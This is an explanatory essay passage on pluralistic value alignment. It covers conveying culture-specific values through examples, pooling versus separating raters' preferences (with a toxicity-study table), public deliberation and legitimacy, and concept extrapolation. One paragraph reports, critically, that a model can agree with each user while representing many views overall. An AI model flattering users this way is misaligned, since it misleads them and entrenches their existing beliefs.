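Even people's own examples may not convey a value to outsiders. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) describes the Korean word *jeong*, which means a bond that is more than liking someone but less than love. It is never romantic and always takes time to grow. Kim says that explaining it properly would require explaining a lot about Korean culture.

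Short examples would convey *jeong* poorly. Two neighbours sharing a meal might have it after twenty years but not after two days, and a photograph of the meal would look the same in both cases. Korean labellers who knew the history could label the two cases differently, but a model given only the photographs could not learn the difference. Labellers from elsewhere might not think to ask about the history, and might label both cases "affection". The team would need longer examples, chosen by people who know which details matter.

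### Whose examples should count

Once the examples convey what each group means, the team still has to decide what to do when groups disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) splits this into two decisions. The first is whether the model should present a range of views, follow whichever view a user specifies, or give each answer as often as people do. The second is which people to use as the reference for judging success.

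A team can choose a single reference group for its experience. Doctors, for example, would notice a tenfold overdose that others might miss. AI companies also rely largely on a single group. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), they write the policies that define good behaviour and train their models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its policy, the Model Spec, and argues that a readable document gives more people something concrete to question and improve. But people outside the group still have no vote, and the model picks up the group's blind spots. As *Justice After Identity* (2026) puts it, a system trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

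Pooling gives more people influence and still produces one model that everyone can use, but the result depends heavily on the pooling method. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI answers to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of combining conflicting ratings.

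| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

In this study, how the models were fitted to the ratings made more difference than who gave the ratings. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by only 0.035, less than half the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating. When models were trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, one algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by 0.020, using the same data.

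The results only partly support Ali and colleagues' conclusion that including more perspectives improves safety. Unanimous ratings were rare, so the version trained on them had much less data. The toxicity scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A low score therefore means that an answer seems harmless by GPT-4o-mini's standard, which may differ from the standard of the minority whose ratings the researchers kept.

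A pooled model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting each group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other preferring the same option. A model that reverses these figures gets the overall preference right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Separate maps avoid this error, and they can be made without a separate model for every group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a method called Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group using a few examples. The main drawback of separate maps is that each has less data behind it. If a team surveys 1,000 people and divides them into 40 groups of 25, the typical sampling error for an evenly split question rises from about 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample to 10 for each group. Even a large sample may represent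 a community badly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method, which combined models of different communities, for assuming that each model represents its community well. It calls this assumption strong and hard to test.

Separate maps can also leave people with a model that only repeats what they already believe. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can represent many views across the population and still agree with each user. Some decisions also affect several groups at once. If a doctor posts a blunt warning to a patient on a public forum, the site must leave it up or remove it, no matter which maps it uses.

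Public deliberation is one way to make such decisions. Participants can hear each other's reasons, correct factual mistakes and revise their labels, which a survey doesn't allow. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes one such process, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about what matters in particular situations. The process combines their answers into a statement of values they endorse. People who consider the process fair may also accept a result they would not have chosen.

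So far, these processes have been small, and the companies that run them decide what to do with the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried democratic deliberation but that neither has fully incorporated the results into its models. In a more limited exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. Respondents could object to what the spec said, but OpenAI wrote it and chose which objections to accept.

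Deliberation also makes separate maps more practical for a contested concept, because participants need to discuss only the cases where the maps conflict.

### What a map can and cannot decide

Some researchers object that no technical method can settle whose values should count. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected accept someone's right to set the goals. A map could match the moderators' judgements perfectly without giving them any authority over patients. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites the philosopher Margit Sutrop's related warning that developers may expect capable AI to answer moral questions that society has not yet settled.

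The objection is right about authority, but a map can still show people what they are deciding. Suppose the team applies both groups' maps to 1,000 new texts. The doctors' map flags 40 and the moderators' map flags 55, with 25 flagged by both, so the maps disagree on 45 texts. A public panel could read all 45 in an afternoon and argue about particular cases instead of the word "harm". If the team had pooled the two groups' examples into one map, it would not have found these disagreements.

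Some of the 45 disagreements on the list will come from errors in the maps, which the team can find by asking both groups to label those texts. Harms that neither group thought to mention won't appear on the list. Whoever chooses the 1,000 texts also influences which disagreements come up, so members of the panel should be able to add their own texts.

### Extending a value to new cases

Any set of examples eventually becomes out of date. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain always went together. Heart surgery then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons because their patients' hearts stop during the operation,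 even though the patients may be out of bed the next day.

Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown *model splintering*. In their view, almost every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together, and the concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value or a goal, they call this *value extrapolation*.

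Training examples can hide the need for it. Franklin and colleagues mention a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat them. It was useless for patients who had not yet received treatment.

Concepts learned from examples often extend to new cases. *MAxBench* (2026) found that representations computed from some instances of a concept often led a language model to produce instances that were not in the training examples. But producing a new instance is easier than deciding a disputed one. The example of the two reporters for the diamond vault shows that agreement on every observed case doesn't guarantee agreement on unobserved ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves that extending the agreement requires some assumption about structure that connects the two sets of cases. For a value, that assumption includes a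 judgement about which features matter.

Suppose a company shuts down a chatbot that a lonely user depends on, and the user is devastated. In the doctors' examples of harm, suffering usually came with an injury or a medical error, and in the moderators' examples it usually came with a hostile message. This user suffers without any of these. A model trained on either set might not classify the case as harm, and the examples don't show whether the doctors or moderators would.

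Franklin and colleagues recommend testing systems regularly on varied data and continuing to train the systems after release. A system could also stop and ask when features that usually occur together do not. Each of these steps requires new labels, so the team has to choose a reference group again. The original doctors and moderators may have no special knowledge of dependence on chatbots, and people who have lost a chatbot might notice things that neither group would think to mention.
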